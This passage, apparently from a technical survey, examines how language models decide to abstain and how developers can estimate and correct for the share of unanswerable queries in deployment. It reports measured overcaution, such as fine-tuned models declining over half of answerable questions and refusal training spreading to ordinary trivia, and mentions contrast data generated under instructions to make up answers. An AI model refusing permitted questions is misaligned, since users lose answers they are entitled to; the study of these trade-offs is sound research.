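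The improvement did not always carry over to new datasets. After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 with CRaFT gave 19.0% correct and 27.5% wrong answers on Natural Questions, compared with 31.1% and 38.6% for the untrained model with the cautious prompt. Choosing the same number of extra refusals at random would have removed more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Fine-tuning itself probably caused the poor result, because training without any refusals also cut correct answers there, from 40.3% to 21.0%.

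### Removing doubtful examples

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also discard doubtful examples, but identify them from the model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from this activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. For the questions nearest the probe's decision boundary, its AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than chance. An and colleagues attribute this to unreliable labels, for example from lucky guesses. They therefore fine-tuned only on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, using the probe's predictions as labels.

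To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-8B on different quarters of the data and scored each version on TriviaQA by averaging its F1 for answering and its F1 for abstaining. The farthest quarter scored 77.6, a middle quarter 74.6 and the nearest 73.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning. Training on only the farthest 6.25% of questions lowered the score to 68.1. The comparison between quarters isolates the quality of the labels only if each quarter contained the same share of refusals. When An and colleagues varied that share alone, correct and wrong answers rose and fell together.

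An F1 score can improve because a threshold moved, so the separate rates of correct and wrong answers are more informative. An and colleagues report these rates for questions with retrieved text that included distracting passages. The results depended on when the probe read the model's activity. When it read the activity after the model had written an answer, discarding doubtful examples raised correct answers from 50.0% to 53.4% and cut wrong ones from 15.7% to 13.0%. When it read the activity before the answer, correct answers fell from 63.3% to 49.1% and wrong ones from 16.8% to 11.4%. Only about 28% of the extra refusals in that case avoided an error, compared with the 21% expected from random refusals.

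### Refusal tokens

Retraining a model for each level of caution is expensive. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made the level adjustable after training. They began every training response with a special token, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The fine-tuned model first chooses between these tokens and then writes a matching response. Before the model writes the response, the software can read the probability of the refusal token and force a refusal whenever it exceeds a threshold T. This is the explicit threshold that the earlier derivation assumed, and a developer can change it when the rate of unanswerable queries in deployment changes.

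Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 200,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat and roughly 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot. The refusals covered harmful requests as well as incomplete, unsupported and otherwise unanswerable ones. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering the threshold T to 0.1 raised correct refusals, averaged over five categories, from 91% to 94%, and needless refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. The model refused more often in both cases, as one would expect from moving a threshold along a trade-off curve.

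Separate refusal tokens for each category did better. Setting T to 0.1 for only the two categories that the model refused least raised correct refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other. Needless refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%, or about one more question out of 379. Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new questions.

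The refusal token has two limitations for anyone who wants to calculate T from a base rate. Its probabilities are not well calibrated, so trying several thresholds on labelled questions is safer than calculating one. The predicted refusal rate differed from the actual one by 0.27 on average, and by 0.23 after a standard correction. The token also doesn't fully determine whether the response is a refusal. Of the 323 responses that began with the token for ordinary answers, 46 were refusals.

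### Contrast examples

Training a model on a small number of refusals can make it refuse largely unrelated questions. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues wrote about 2,000 refusals for questions that the model could not answer without knowing the date or recent news, such as a question about Australia's unemployment rate "last month". They mixed between 1% and 100% of these refusals into Alpaca, an instruction dataset that contains almost no refusals. Adding as few as 200 made the model refuse more questions on other subjects. With all 2,000, it refused about 15% of ordinary TriviaQA questions, up from about 0%.

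The rate of needless refusals more likely reflects the share of refusals among short factual questions than their share of the whole training set. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so even the full set of refusals was less than 4% of the data. But Alpaca consists largely of instructions to write or edit something, so refusals were probably a much larger share of the short factual questions. If 5% of a product's queries were unanswerable, the same rate of needless refusals would produce about 142 of them per 1,000 queries, compared with at most 50 correct refusals.

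Jain and colleagues then added one contrast example for every refusal. Each was a question about a news event between 1990 and 2020, with the exact date and an answer. Refusals on TriviaQA no longer rose, and neither did refusals in the other CoCoNot categories, which had gone from about 40% to 50% without contrast examples. Those extra CoCoNot refusals were mostly correct, so the contrast examples prevented useful refusals as well as the unwanted ones on TriviaQA.

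A larger model wrote the answers in this contrast data, under instructions to make up information if necessary. The experiment therefore shows that contrast examples keep a model answering, but not that its answers are right. Anyone who copies the method should use verified answers, or the model may learn to invent facts about the kind of question on which it ought to be careful.

Contrast examples helped even when they were scarce. In the CoCoNot experiment without refusal tokens, adding about 1,000 contrast examples to the 10,000 refusals cut needless refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%. Correct refusals, averaged over the five categories, barely changed, from 88.4% to 87.6%. Refusals made up about 4.7% of the whole training set in both cases, so if only the overall share mattered, the results should have been almost the same. But among questions resembling those refused, the share of refusals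 fell from nearly 100% to about 91%, which gave the model some examples from which to learn what distinguishes the questions with answers.

One pair of results could still reflect a threshold moving along a flat stretch of the curve, where needless refusals fall with almost no loss of correct ones. Adding the refusal token to the contrast examples makes that unlikely, because correct refusals rose to 90.8% and needless ones fell to 13.3%, both better than without contrast examples or tokens. The token itself improved both rates for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but for Mistral it raised both correct and needless refusals, which may only reflect extra caution.

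An and colleagues got better results by removing examples near the boundary, which seems to contradict this advice, but the labels differ in reliability. It is easy to check whether a question includes a date, so a contrast example teaches the model a real distinction. A model may get an obscure trivia question right or wrong by luck, and training on such labels teaches it nothing reliable.

### More caution and fewer answers

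*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are about features added after March 2025, such as copper horse armour, and the search tool covers only older pages. Models may answer from memory or from the pages they retrieve.

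Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to answer only from retrieved documents. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while the original attempted about 98% (implied by its accuracy overall and on attempted questions). The 7B version shows the same pattern. It correctly abstained on 89.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 42.7% of the answerable ones. On the questions they attempted, both trained models were about as accurate as the original models.

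If 5% of queries were unanswerable, 1,000 queries would include 950 answerable ones and 50 unanswerable ones. Trust-Align 3B would abstain on 536 of the answerable queries and 45 of the unanswerable ones, so about 92% of its abstentions would be needless.

Some of these abstentions withhold wrong answers, though. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, the original model scored an average of 43.2%. On the other 305, it would have scored about 57%. Trust-Align 3B therefore declines somewhat harder questions, but many of its abstentions still replace a correct answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, neither model would be much more useful than one that never answers when 5% of queries are unanswerable, because both are wrong on about half of the answerable questions they attempt.

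Thakur and colleagues caution that they tested these models outside the settings their developers trained them for. Trust-Align models are supposed to abstain if the documents lack the answer, even if they could answer without the documents. But the search found the relevant passage for 91% of answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only a small part of a 56% needless abstention rate.

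They conclude that fine-tuning moves these models along the existing trade-off rather than beyond it. But that trade-off is a frontier drawn from the best combinations of rates among 40 configurations of other models, most of them much larger. A 3-billion-parameter model could improve its own trade-off considerably and still only reach that frontier. Abstain-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to abstain, may have done so. Its rates of correct and needless abstention were 87.7% and 26.9%, compared with 75.7% and 24.1% for the original model given the same prompt.

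Raising a sensible threshold removes the least reliable answers first, so each additional needless abstention should bring no more correct abstentions than the earlier ones did on average. The original model gained 3.1 points of correct abstention per point of needless abstention. If training had only moved the threshold, another 2.8 points of needless abstention should have added at most 8.8 points of correct abstention. Abstain-R1 added 12, but the excess is only about ten questions out of 300, so it could be chance.

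### Refusals that depend on the instruction

Much of the apparent effect of Abstain-R1's training comes from its prompt. With Thakur and colleagues' standard prompt, the original Qwen model abstained on 35.7% of unanswerable questions and about 2% of answerable ones. Abstain-R1's prompt template raised these rates to 75.7% and 24.1% before any fine-tuning. Changing the prompt and the model together raises correct abstention by 52 points, but 40 of those points come from the prompt.

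Llama 3 behaved similarly in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. With an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, it went from refusing almost no MMLU questions to refusing a third of them. Its correct answers fell by 16.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 16.1. In cases like these, the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data explains little, because the same trained model can be cautious with one prompt and not with another.

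The instruction can also change which questions are answerable. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from another benchmark that restricts models to answering from the supplied text, and gave them one passage per question. Nine configurations of six models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones, up from 5–19% under the standard prompt. The question had been written from the supplied passage in only 46% of cases, so many of the refusals of "answerable" questions were correct under the stricter instruction, which had in effect raised the base rate of unanswerable questions.

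A developer who measures abstention rates with one prompt should measure them again after rewriting it. The new prompt may move the threshold so that it no longer suits the rate of unanswerable queries in deployment, even if the users and the model haven't changed.

### Movement along the curve or a better curve

The next table applies the same test to each change for which both abstention rates are available. The last column gives the effect on 1,000 queries if 5% of them are unanswerable.

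| Change | Correct abstention | Needless abstention | Likely effect | Correct / needless abstentions per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples added (Jain and colleagues) | 88% → 88% | 32% → 18% | Better curve | 0 / −129 |
| Refusal token then added (Jain and colleagues) | 88% → 91% | 18% → 13% | Better curve | +2 / −47 |
| T then lowered to 0.1 (Jain and colleagues) | 91% → 94% | 13% → 23% | Along the curve | +2 / +90 |
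| Trust-Align 3B training (Thakur and colleagues) | 36% → 89% | 2% → 56% | Mostly along the curve | +27 / +513 |
| Abstain-R1's prompt on the original model (Thakur and colleagues) | 36% → 76% | 2% → 24% | Mostly along the curve | +20 / +206 |
| Abstain-R1 training, same prompt (Thakur and colleagues) | 76% → 88% | 24% → 27% | Perhaps a better curve | +6 / +27 |

The first three rows exaggerate the effect on ordinary traffic, because every answerable question in that test was designed to resemble one that a model should refuse. Most users' questions are easier to recognise as answerable.

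The evidence on CRaFT and on An and colleagues' filtering is less clear. Both methods changed how often models refused. Some comparisons also show better judgement, but others show refusals that were little better than random, or worse. The base-rate account still holds in a narrower form, in which a model is more likely to refuse a question when the share of refusals among similar training questions is higher. The overall share of refusals in training is a good guide only if the answerable and unanswerable examples resemble each other, as they do in Shi and colleagues' altered maths problems. It can be almost irrelevant in a general chat dataset with a block of refusals added.

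When the share of unanswerable queries in deployment differs from the share in training, better judgement helps at any base rate, while moving the threshold helps only if the difference is in one direction. Trust-Align 3B's caution might suit a service where most queries are unanswerable. The gain from contrast examples would also help there, but it is largest where nearly every query has an answer.

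## Estimating the deployment rate and correcting for it

Before adjusting a threshold for real traffic, a developer has to find out what share of that traffic is unanswerable. The abstention count in the logs is not a reliable measure of this, because it includes needless abstentions and misses unanswerable questions that the system answered. Statisticians have several methods for estimating the true rate from such counts. Most were designed for medical diagnosis, because the share of patients with a disease varies between hospitals and seasons.

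### The label-shift assumption

All of these methods assume label shift, as the threshold correction did. Write x for everything the system receives with a query, including any retrieved text, and y for the query's class, answerable or unanswerable. Lipton and colleagues state the assumption as

P(x | y) in deployment = P(x | y) in training

for every class, while the base rate P(y) may change. Their example is a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it finds pneumonia in 5% of them. An outbreak makes the disease more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. The true January figure may well be above 5%, since the model learned to treat pneumonia as rare.

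The system's behaviour depends only on x, so under this assumption it abstains on each kind of question as often in deployment as it did in testing. Lipton and colleagues also require that the training data contain both kinds of question and that the system's outputs differ between them.

The usual alternative to label shift is covariate shift, where the mixture of inputs changes but P(y | x) does not. This assumption fails in a pneumonia epidemic, when a cough indicates pneumonia more often than it did before. But where covariate shift describes the traffic, a calibrated model's probabilities are already right, and correcting them for label shift would make them wrong. Real unanswerable questions can easily violate the label-shift assumption, so every estimate below depends on checking it.

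### Inverting the error rates

The simplest method needs only the abstention rate in the logs and the two rates from testing. If r is the observed abstention rate, a the correct abstention rate and b the needless one, then

r = πa + (1 − π)b

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (r − b) / (a − b)

The hypothetical system from earlier has a = 80% and b = 10%. If it abstains on 13.5% of real queries, the base rate is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%. A developer who used the abstention rate itself as the estimate would get almost three times the actual base rate.

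Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen warn that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lipton and colleagues' Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) does the same calculation for any number of classes. In place of a and b, it uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each output for each true class. BBSE works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix can be inverted. With two classes, this only requires a and b to differ.

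Lipton and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, the base rate has changed if and only if the distribution of outputs has changed. A developer can therefore detect a shift without labelling any real queries, by testing whether the abstention rate in the logs differs from the rate on the test set.

Estimating the size of the shift is harder, especially at low base rates. Suppose that 5% of queries are unanswerable, but that the system abstains needlessly on 12% of answerable queries in traffic, not the 10% measured in testing. It then abstains on 15.4% of all queries, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 7.7%. If the needless abstention rate in traffic were 5%, the estimate would be −1.8%. An error in the correct abstention rate changes the estimate much less. If that rate were 70% instead of 80%, and the needless rate were 10% as measured, the estimate would be 4.3%.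 Because there are 19 answerable queries for every unanswerable one, an error in the needless abstention rate has 19 times the effect of an equal error in the correct abstention rate.

So the needless abstention rate is the one to measure carefully, and measuring it takes a lot of data. If the rate is 10%, a test on 1,000 answerable questions has a 95% margin of error of nearly two percentage points. That becomes 2.5 points in the estimated base rate.

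Dividing by a − b magnifies every error, especially when the system is bad at telling the two kinds of question apart. For Trust-Align 3B, the fine-tuned model that abstained on 89% of unanswerable Minecraft questions and 56% of answerable ones, the difference is only 33 points. A two-point error in its needless abstention rate would move an estimate of 5% by nearly six points. Instead of the system's own abstentions, the developer can use any detector of unanswerable questions, including one that is too slow or expensive to run on every query.

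### Small samples

When a and b are close and the test set is small, the measured difference between them can be almost zero by chance, which can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. For example, if a detector flags 30% of 100 unanswerable questions and 20% of 100 answerable ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points.

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by shrinking the estimated shift towards zero. Each class has a weight, its new rate divided by its old one. If the base rate falls from 33% to 5%, the weight is 0.15 for unanswerable questions and 1.425 for answerable ones. The method estimates the weights with a penalty for distance from 1, their value when there is no shift, then applies only a fraction λ of the estimated change. With λ = 0.5, the developer would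 act as if the base rate were 19%, halfway between 33% and 5%.

On two image datasets, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that partial correction with few samples improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and no correction. With many samples and a large shift, full correction was best. For unanswerable queries, though, the training rate is a poor value to pull the estimate towards, because it often comes from how somebody assembled a dataset, as with the one third in SQuAD 2.0, and doesn't measure how often users ask unanswerable questions. Last month's estimate, or the rate in a similar product, would be a more sensible choice.

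A Bayesian version can use such knowledge. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) start from a prior distribution over possible base rates and update it with the observed counts. This gives a range of plausible rates, none of them negative, instead of a single number. If the example system abstains on 8 of its first 100 queries, plain inversion gives a base rate of −2.9%. If the developer treats a and b as known and starts with no view about the base rate, the Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that it is below about 8%. A sample of 100 queries doesn't justify a more precise estimate. In simulations with five classes, Ziegler and Czyż found that their single best estimates were mostly about as accurate as BBSE's, so the main benefit is a realistic margin of error.

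### Expectation-maximisation

Error-rate inversion treats all abstentions alike, whether the system was nearly certain that a question had no answer or only slightly inclined to think so. Saerens and colleagues use the probabilities themselves. Their method is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved labels. It has four steps:

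1. Take the training share s as the first guess at the deployment rate.
2. Rescale each query's probability of being unanswerable from s to the current guess, using the odds formula given earlier.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The table shows this for five queries and a classifier trained on an even split. In the first iteration, the guess equals the training share, so the probabilities don't change and their average is 0.36. In the second iteration, the prior odds fall from 1 to 0.36/0.64, or 0.5625. Multiplying each query's odds by 0.5625 gives a new average probability of 0.287.

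| Query | Iteration 1 (guess 50%) | Iteration 2 (guess 36%) | After convergence (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Average, the next guess** | 0.36 | 0.287 | 0.203 |

The third iteration gives 0.25, and the guesses settle at 0.203, or about one query in five. The method also corrects the individual probabilities, so query B's probability of being unanswerable falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

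Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. Later work proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that, with two classes, EM's result is the unique solution of a single equation, which a developer can solve directly.

To test the method, Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on equal numbers of two classes of artificial data, then applied them to sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. These are averages over ten runs:

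| True rate | EM estimate | Estimate from inverted error rates | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |

EM was closer to the truth at low rates, but both methods' estimates were too high. The networks' errors probably explain most of this. Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the training examples, which a network usually classifies better than new ones, so the real false positive rate would have been higher than the rate used in the formula. This is the same mistake as assuming a needless abstention rate of 10% when it is 12%. In a second experiment, cutting the sample of new cases from 1,000 to 100 made little difference to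 the estimates, while cutting the training set made them worse, so collecting more traffic will not correct for a poor classifier.

When the true rate was 50% and no correction was needed, EM lowered accuracy very slightly. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the old and new rates fit the outputs. The test correctly identified whether the rate had changed in all ten runs at each rate.

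### Why calibration needs a bias term

EM attributes any unexpected pattern in the probabilities to a change in the base rate, even when the cause is a classifier that overestimates the probability that queries are unanswerable. If the classifier in the five-query example had given every query twice the correct odds of being unanswerable, query A would start at 0.95 and query B at 0.67, and EM would converge to a base rate of 40% instead of 20%.

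The standard remedy for overconfident neural networks, temperature scaling, would not help here. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, which the developer fits on labelled held-out data. This moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, but never across it, so no temperature can bring query B from 0.67 back to 0.5. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, add a constant for each class. With two classes, their method is the same as Platt scaling, an older technique:

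corrected log-odds = (original log-odds) / T + c

In the example, T = 1 and c = −log 2 undo the doubling exactly. A change in base rate also adds a constant to the log-odds, so if a model generally abstains too much or too little, EM cannot distinguish that error from a base-rate shift.

Alexandari and colleagues also change the base rate that EM uses for the original data, replacing the share of labels with the average of the calibrated probabilities on held-out data. The two should agree if calibration has worked, but if it hasn't, only the average guarantees that EM will leave the rate unchanged when nothing has shifted. When they used the share of labels without bias correction, EM performed badly and sometimes made the predictions worse.

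With both changes, EM was more accurate than BBSE and its regularised version on several image datasets, including one of eye scans for diabetic retinopathy. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes this advantage to information that BBSE discards. BBSE amounts to a version of the same likelihood method with very coarse calibration, which gives every query with the same output the same probability.

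*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs less exact calibration. It first counts the classes among the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining predictions in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one using the running count, and adds the result to that count. The method beat EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it assumes that the classifier is confident about most inputs and almost always right when it is confident. Detectors of unanswerable questions seldom come close to meeting these conditions, so EM with a bias term looks like the safer choice here.

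### Labelling a sample of real queries

Both methods avoid labelling real traffic, but direct labelling often takes less effort than expected. The example system has a test set of 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, and 10,000 logged queries. Inverting the error rates gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points around a base rate of 5%, even if label shift holds exactly. Labelling about 250 randomly chosen queries gives the same margin without assuming label shift.

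Developers need more labels when unanswerable questions are rarer. The threshold formula contains the odds of the deployment rate, so an error of one percentage point matters far more at a rate of 2% than at 30%. The table therefore gives the number of labels needed for a margin of error proportional to the rate.

| Deployment rate | Labels for a margin of half the rate | Labels for a margin of a fifth of the rate |
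|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31 | 195 |
| 10% | 140 | 860 |
| 5% | 290 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |

If the deployment rate is 5%, labeling 290 queries should give an interval from about 2.5% to 7.5%. If a sample of 300 queries contains no unanswerable ones, the rate is very probably below 1%.

The developer can reduce the labeling further by sampling separately from the queries the system abstained on and the queries it answered. At a base rate of 5%, about 30% of the example system's abstentions are on unanswerable questions, compared with about 1% of its answers. If two fifths of the labels go to abstentions and the developer weights the two results by their known shares of traffic, half as many labels give the same precision. The developer can also use these labels to check whether the needless abstention rate in traffic really is 10%.

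Labels can be wrong, and a low base rate magnifies the effect of their errors in the same way. Suppose a language model mislabels 7% of answerable queries and 7% of unanswerable ones, matching the overall error rate of Joren and colleagues' rater. If 5% of queries were truly unanswerable, the model would label 11.3% of all queries unanswerable. Using the rater's error rates to adjust the estimate would correct it on average, but those rates also have to come from carefully checked human labels on the same kind of traffic.

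When a product has a few hundred checked labels, indirect methods are unlikely to do better than direct estimation. They are most useful between rounds of labelling, or when users' queries are too private for staff to read, or when the rate is so low that a random sample would have to be very large.

### Putting the estimate to use

After estimating the deployment rate, the developer can either rescale the system's probabilities or keep them and move the abstention threshold, as derived earlier. Both methods produce the same decisions. Rescaling is better if the product shows probabilities to users or passes them to other software. Moving the threshold is simpler if one number controls abstention, as with Jain and colleagues' refusal token.

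The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. With a training share of one third, a true deployment rate of 5% and equal costs, the right policy is to abstain at likelihood ratios above 19. A developer who uses the estimate of 7.7% will abstain above 12, which is wrong only between 12 and 19. Abstaining in that range costs at most about 0.23 more than answering, near 12, whereas the uncorrected model's worst error costs 0.81 more. In Saerens and colleagues' experiment, at a true rate of 10%, the EM estimate was nearly 50% too high, but correcting with it raised accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the true rate.

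Both EM and the threshold formula divide by the base rate the model has learned, which nobody knows for a language model. A developer who uses a model through an API may not know its training data. Even a developer who fine-tuned the model knows only the overall share of refusals, which can be a poor guide to what the model learned.

One substitute is the implicit prior, the model's average prediction on a development set. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) use it because a model's average probability for a class would equal the true share of that class if the model were calibrated. Suppose a third of the development questions are unanswerable, but the model's average predicted probability of "unanswerable" across the whole set is 20%. If its average on real queries is also 20%, EM will wrongly estimate that the rate has fallen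 when given a prior of one third, but will correctly estimate no change when given a prior of 20%.

The implicit prior needs no labels, but the result is on the model's own scale. In this example, EM would give a rate of 20%, even though a third of the queries are still unanswerable. A developer can therefore use the result to tell whether the rate has changed and in which direction, but shouldn't use it as the deployment rate when calculating costs.

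A cleaner solution is to calibrate the model's probabilities on labelled development data. If 50% of the questions in that data are unanswerable, then 50% is the base rate to divide by, whatever the model learned in training. The questions don't have to come from real traffic, so an existing test set will do if its questions are similar enough to those users ask.

### Two tests of the correction

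Two studies have tested these corrections on a range of tasks, though neither includes unanswerable questions. In the first, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network for each of 30 medical imaging tasks. They then tested each network on sets of held-out images in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

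Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. On the 24 tasks with two classes, thresholds tuned on balanced development data did not transfer to the shifted sets. Temperature scaling was insufficient, for the reason already given. Recalibration with a temperature and a bias term did work, with each labelled example weighted in proportion to its class's expected frequency in deployment. If half the calibration set is unanswerable and the deployment rate is 5%, each unanswerable question would get a weight of 0.1 and each answerable one a weight of 1.9.

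Recalibration combined with the default rule of choosing the most probable class kept calibration error close to zero, even at the largest shift. It reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average compared with no recalibration. The method still worked when Godau and colleagues added random errors to the deployment rates, so a rough estimate of the rate was enough. Among 53 earlier publications using the same datasets, they found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

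Iqbal and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return probabilities rather than text, one for each option on a list that the caller supplies. The main one was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. The five datasets covered requests to assistants, financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question. The researchers simulated shifts by resampling the test data to many different class distributions.

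Moderate shifts did little harm on average, probably because some make the easy classes more common and others the hard ones. With a threshold set for Jev to answer 80% of the development examples, the error rate among its financial sentiment answers rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. But a developer faces one particular shift, and single shifts could be much worse. The largest increase was 22 percentage points for Jev, on hate speech, and 35 points for a smaller open model, on financial sentiment. A fall from 50% unanswerable questions on a benchmark to 5% in real traffic may be closer to one of these extreme cases.

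Label-free EM with the implicit prior helped a little where Jev was badly calibrated. It reduced the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Using the true class shares as the prior made calibration worse. For financial sentiment, Jev's calibration error under shift was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true shares.

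Calibrating on labelled development data before running EM helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, Jev's error under shift was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 after label-free EM and 0.071 after bias-corrected calibration and EM. Most of that gain came from fixing errors that Jev also made without shift. Similarly, when a system abstains badly, a wrong base rate may be the smaller part of the problem.

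EM only rescales probabilities, so it can't correct a probability of zero. In the same study, Jev gave the right option a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of examples, depending on the dataset. A language model that states 100% confidence in an answer presents the same problem, because no change in base rate can turn that answer into an abstention.

In another test, a separate program first chose which group of options to offer. In 6–7% of cases, the group did not contain the right option, so the question was unanswerable from the list. The models built on language models were still 70–84% confident on average in these cases, while a smaller classifier trained on the task was 42–51% confident. Correcting the frequencies of the listed options can't help if "none of these" isn't among them, so a developer who wants to correct for the rate of unanswerable queries needs a system that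 assigns a probability to the query being unanswerable.

Both studies created their shifts by resampling, so the questions or images within each class stayed the same. Their results are therefore close to the best these corrections can achieve.

### Rates that change over time

The methods above assume one shift, from the development data to a fixed deployment rate. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) describes the case where the rate changes gradually and the system has to respond to each input immediately, without first collecting a batch from the new distribution. The rate of unanswerable queries can also jump, for instance when a company launches a product that its help pages don't yet cover.

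The simplest approach is to repeat the estimate on a window of recent queries, but a small window gives a noisy estimate and a large one reacts slowly. With 500 queries, the estimate from inverting the example system's error rates has a margin of error of more than four points, even if a and b are exactly right, so a rise from 5% to 7% would be undetectable. With 10,000 queries, the margin is about one point, but if the rate jumps from 5% to 20%, the window's average will still be only 8% after 2,000 more queries.

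Methods for online label shift are designed to make this compromise automatically. Researchers measure their success by regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true rates in advance. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, combine several learners and prove a limit on regret that grows with the amount of shift, so regret stays small when the rate is stable. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, use regression to track the changing class shares, and their guarantee doesn't require knowing in advance how much the rate will drift. Their method often improved accuracy by 1–3%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) presents an online form of EM that processes each output as it arrives.

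Gains of that size may not justify much added complexity for a product whose rate changes slowly. Labelling 100 random queries a week gives about 1,300 labels a quarter, enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within 1.2 points. In the meantime, a sharp change in the abstention rate can trigger an extra round of labelling.

Changing the threshold changes a and b, so the abstention rate will move even if the traffic hasn't. Estimating the base rate with the old values of a and b will then show a shift that never happened. A developer who updates the threshold regularly can avoid this error by logging each query's score and always estimating the base rate at the same reference threshold, whichever threshold the product currently uses.

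## When the unanswerable questions themselves change

All these corrections assume that users' unanswerable questions resemble those in the developer's test set and differ only in how common they are. But questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, such as missing information or a false premise, and a system may detect one type much more reliably than another. If users ask a different mix of types, the rate of correct abstention measured in testing no longer applies, and the correction can leave the system less cautious than it should be.

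### A change in the mix

A hypothetical system abstains on 95% of questions with missing context, 40% of questions with a false premise and 10% of answerable questions.

| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context / false premise, as shares of unanswerable questions | 90% / 10% | 30% / 70% |
| Correct abstention rate | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Needless abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| True deployment rate | | 20% |
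| Abstention rate in the logs | | 19.3% |
| Deployment rate estimated from the test set's error rates | | 11.7% |

An estimate of 11.7% looks plausible, and collecting more traffic would not correct it. As long as the needless abstention rate b stays the same, the estimate equals

true rate × (a′ − b) / (a − b)

where a is the correct abstention rate in testing and a′ the one in deployment. With equal costs, a deployment rate of 20% calls for abstaining at likelihood ratios above 4. The developer in this example will set the threshold at about 7.5.

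The likelihood ratios are also wrong. A calibrated system learns how common an input is among unanswerable questions as a whole, so each type counts in proportion to its share of the data. False premises make up 10% of the unanswerable questions in the test set but 70% in traffic, so the system gives evidence of a false premise a seventh of the weight it should. For inputs that resemble only one type of unanswerable question, the next table shows how many times more common the input must be among questions of that type than among answerable ones before the system abstains.

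| Rate and mix that the system assumes | Missing context | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, true mix | 13 | 5.7 |
| True rate, test set's mix | 4.4 | 40 |
| Estimated rate, test set's mix | 8.4 | 75 |

After the correction, the system answers questions with false premises far too readily and is slightly too cautious about questions with missing context. Knowing the true rate would only partly help, because the threshold for false premises would still be seven times too high and the system would become even more cautious about missing context.

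### How much detection varies

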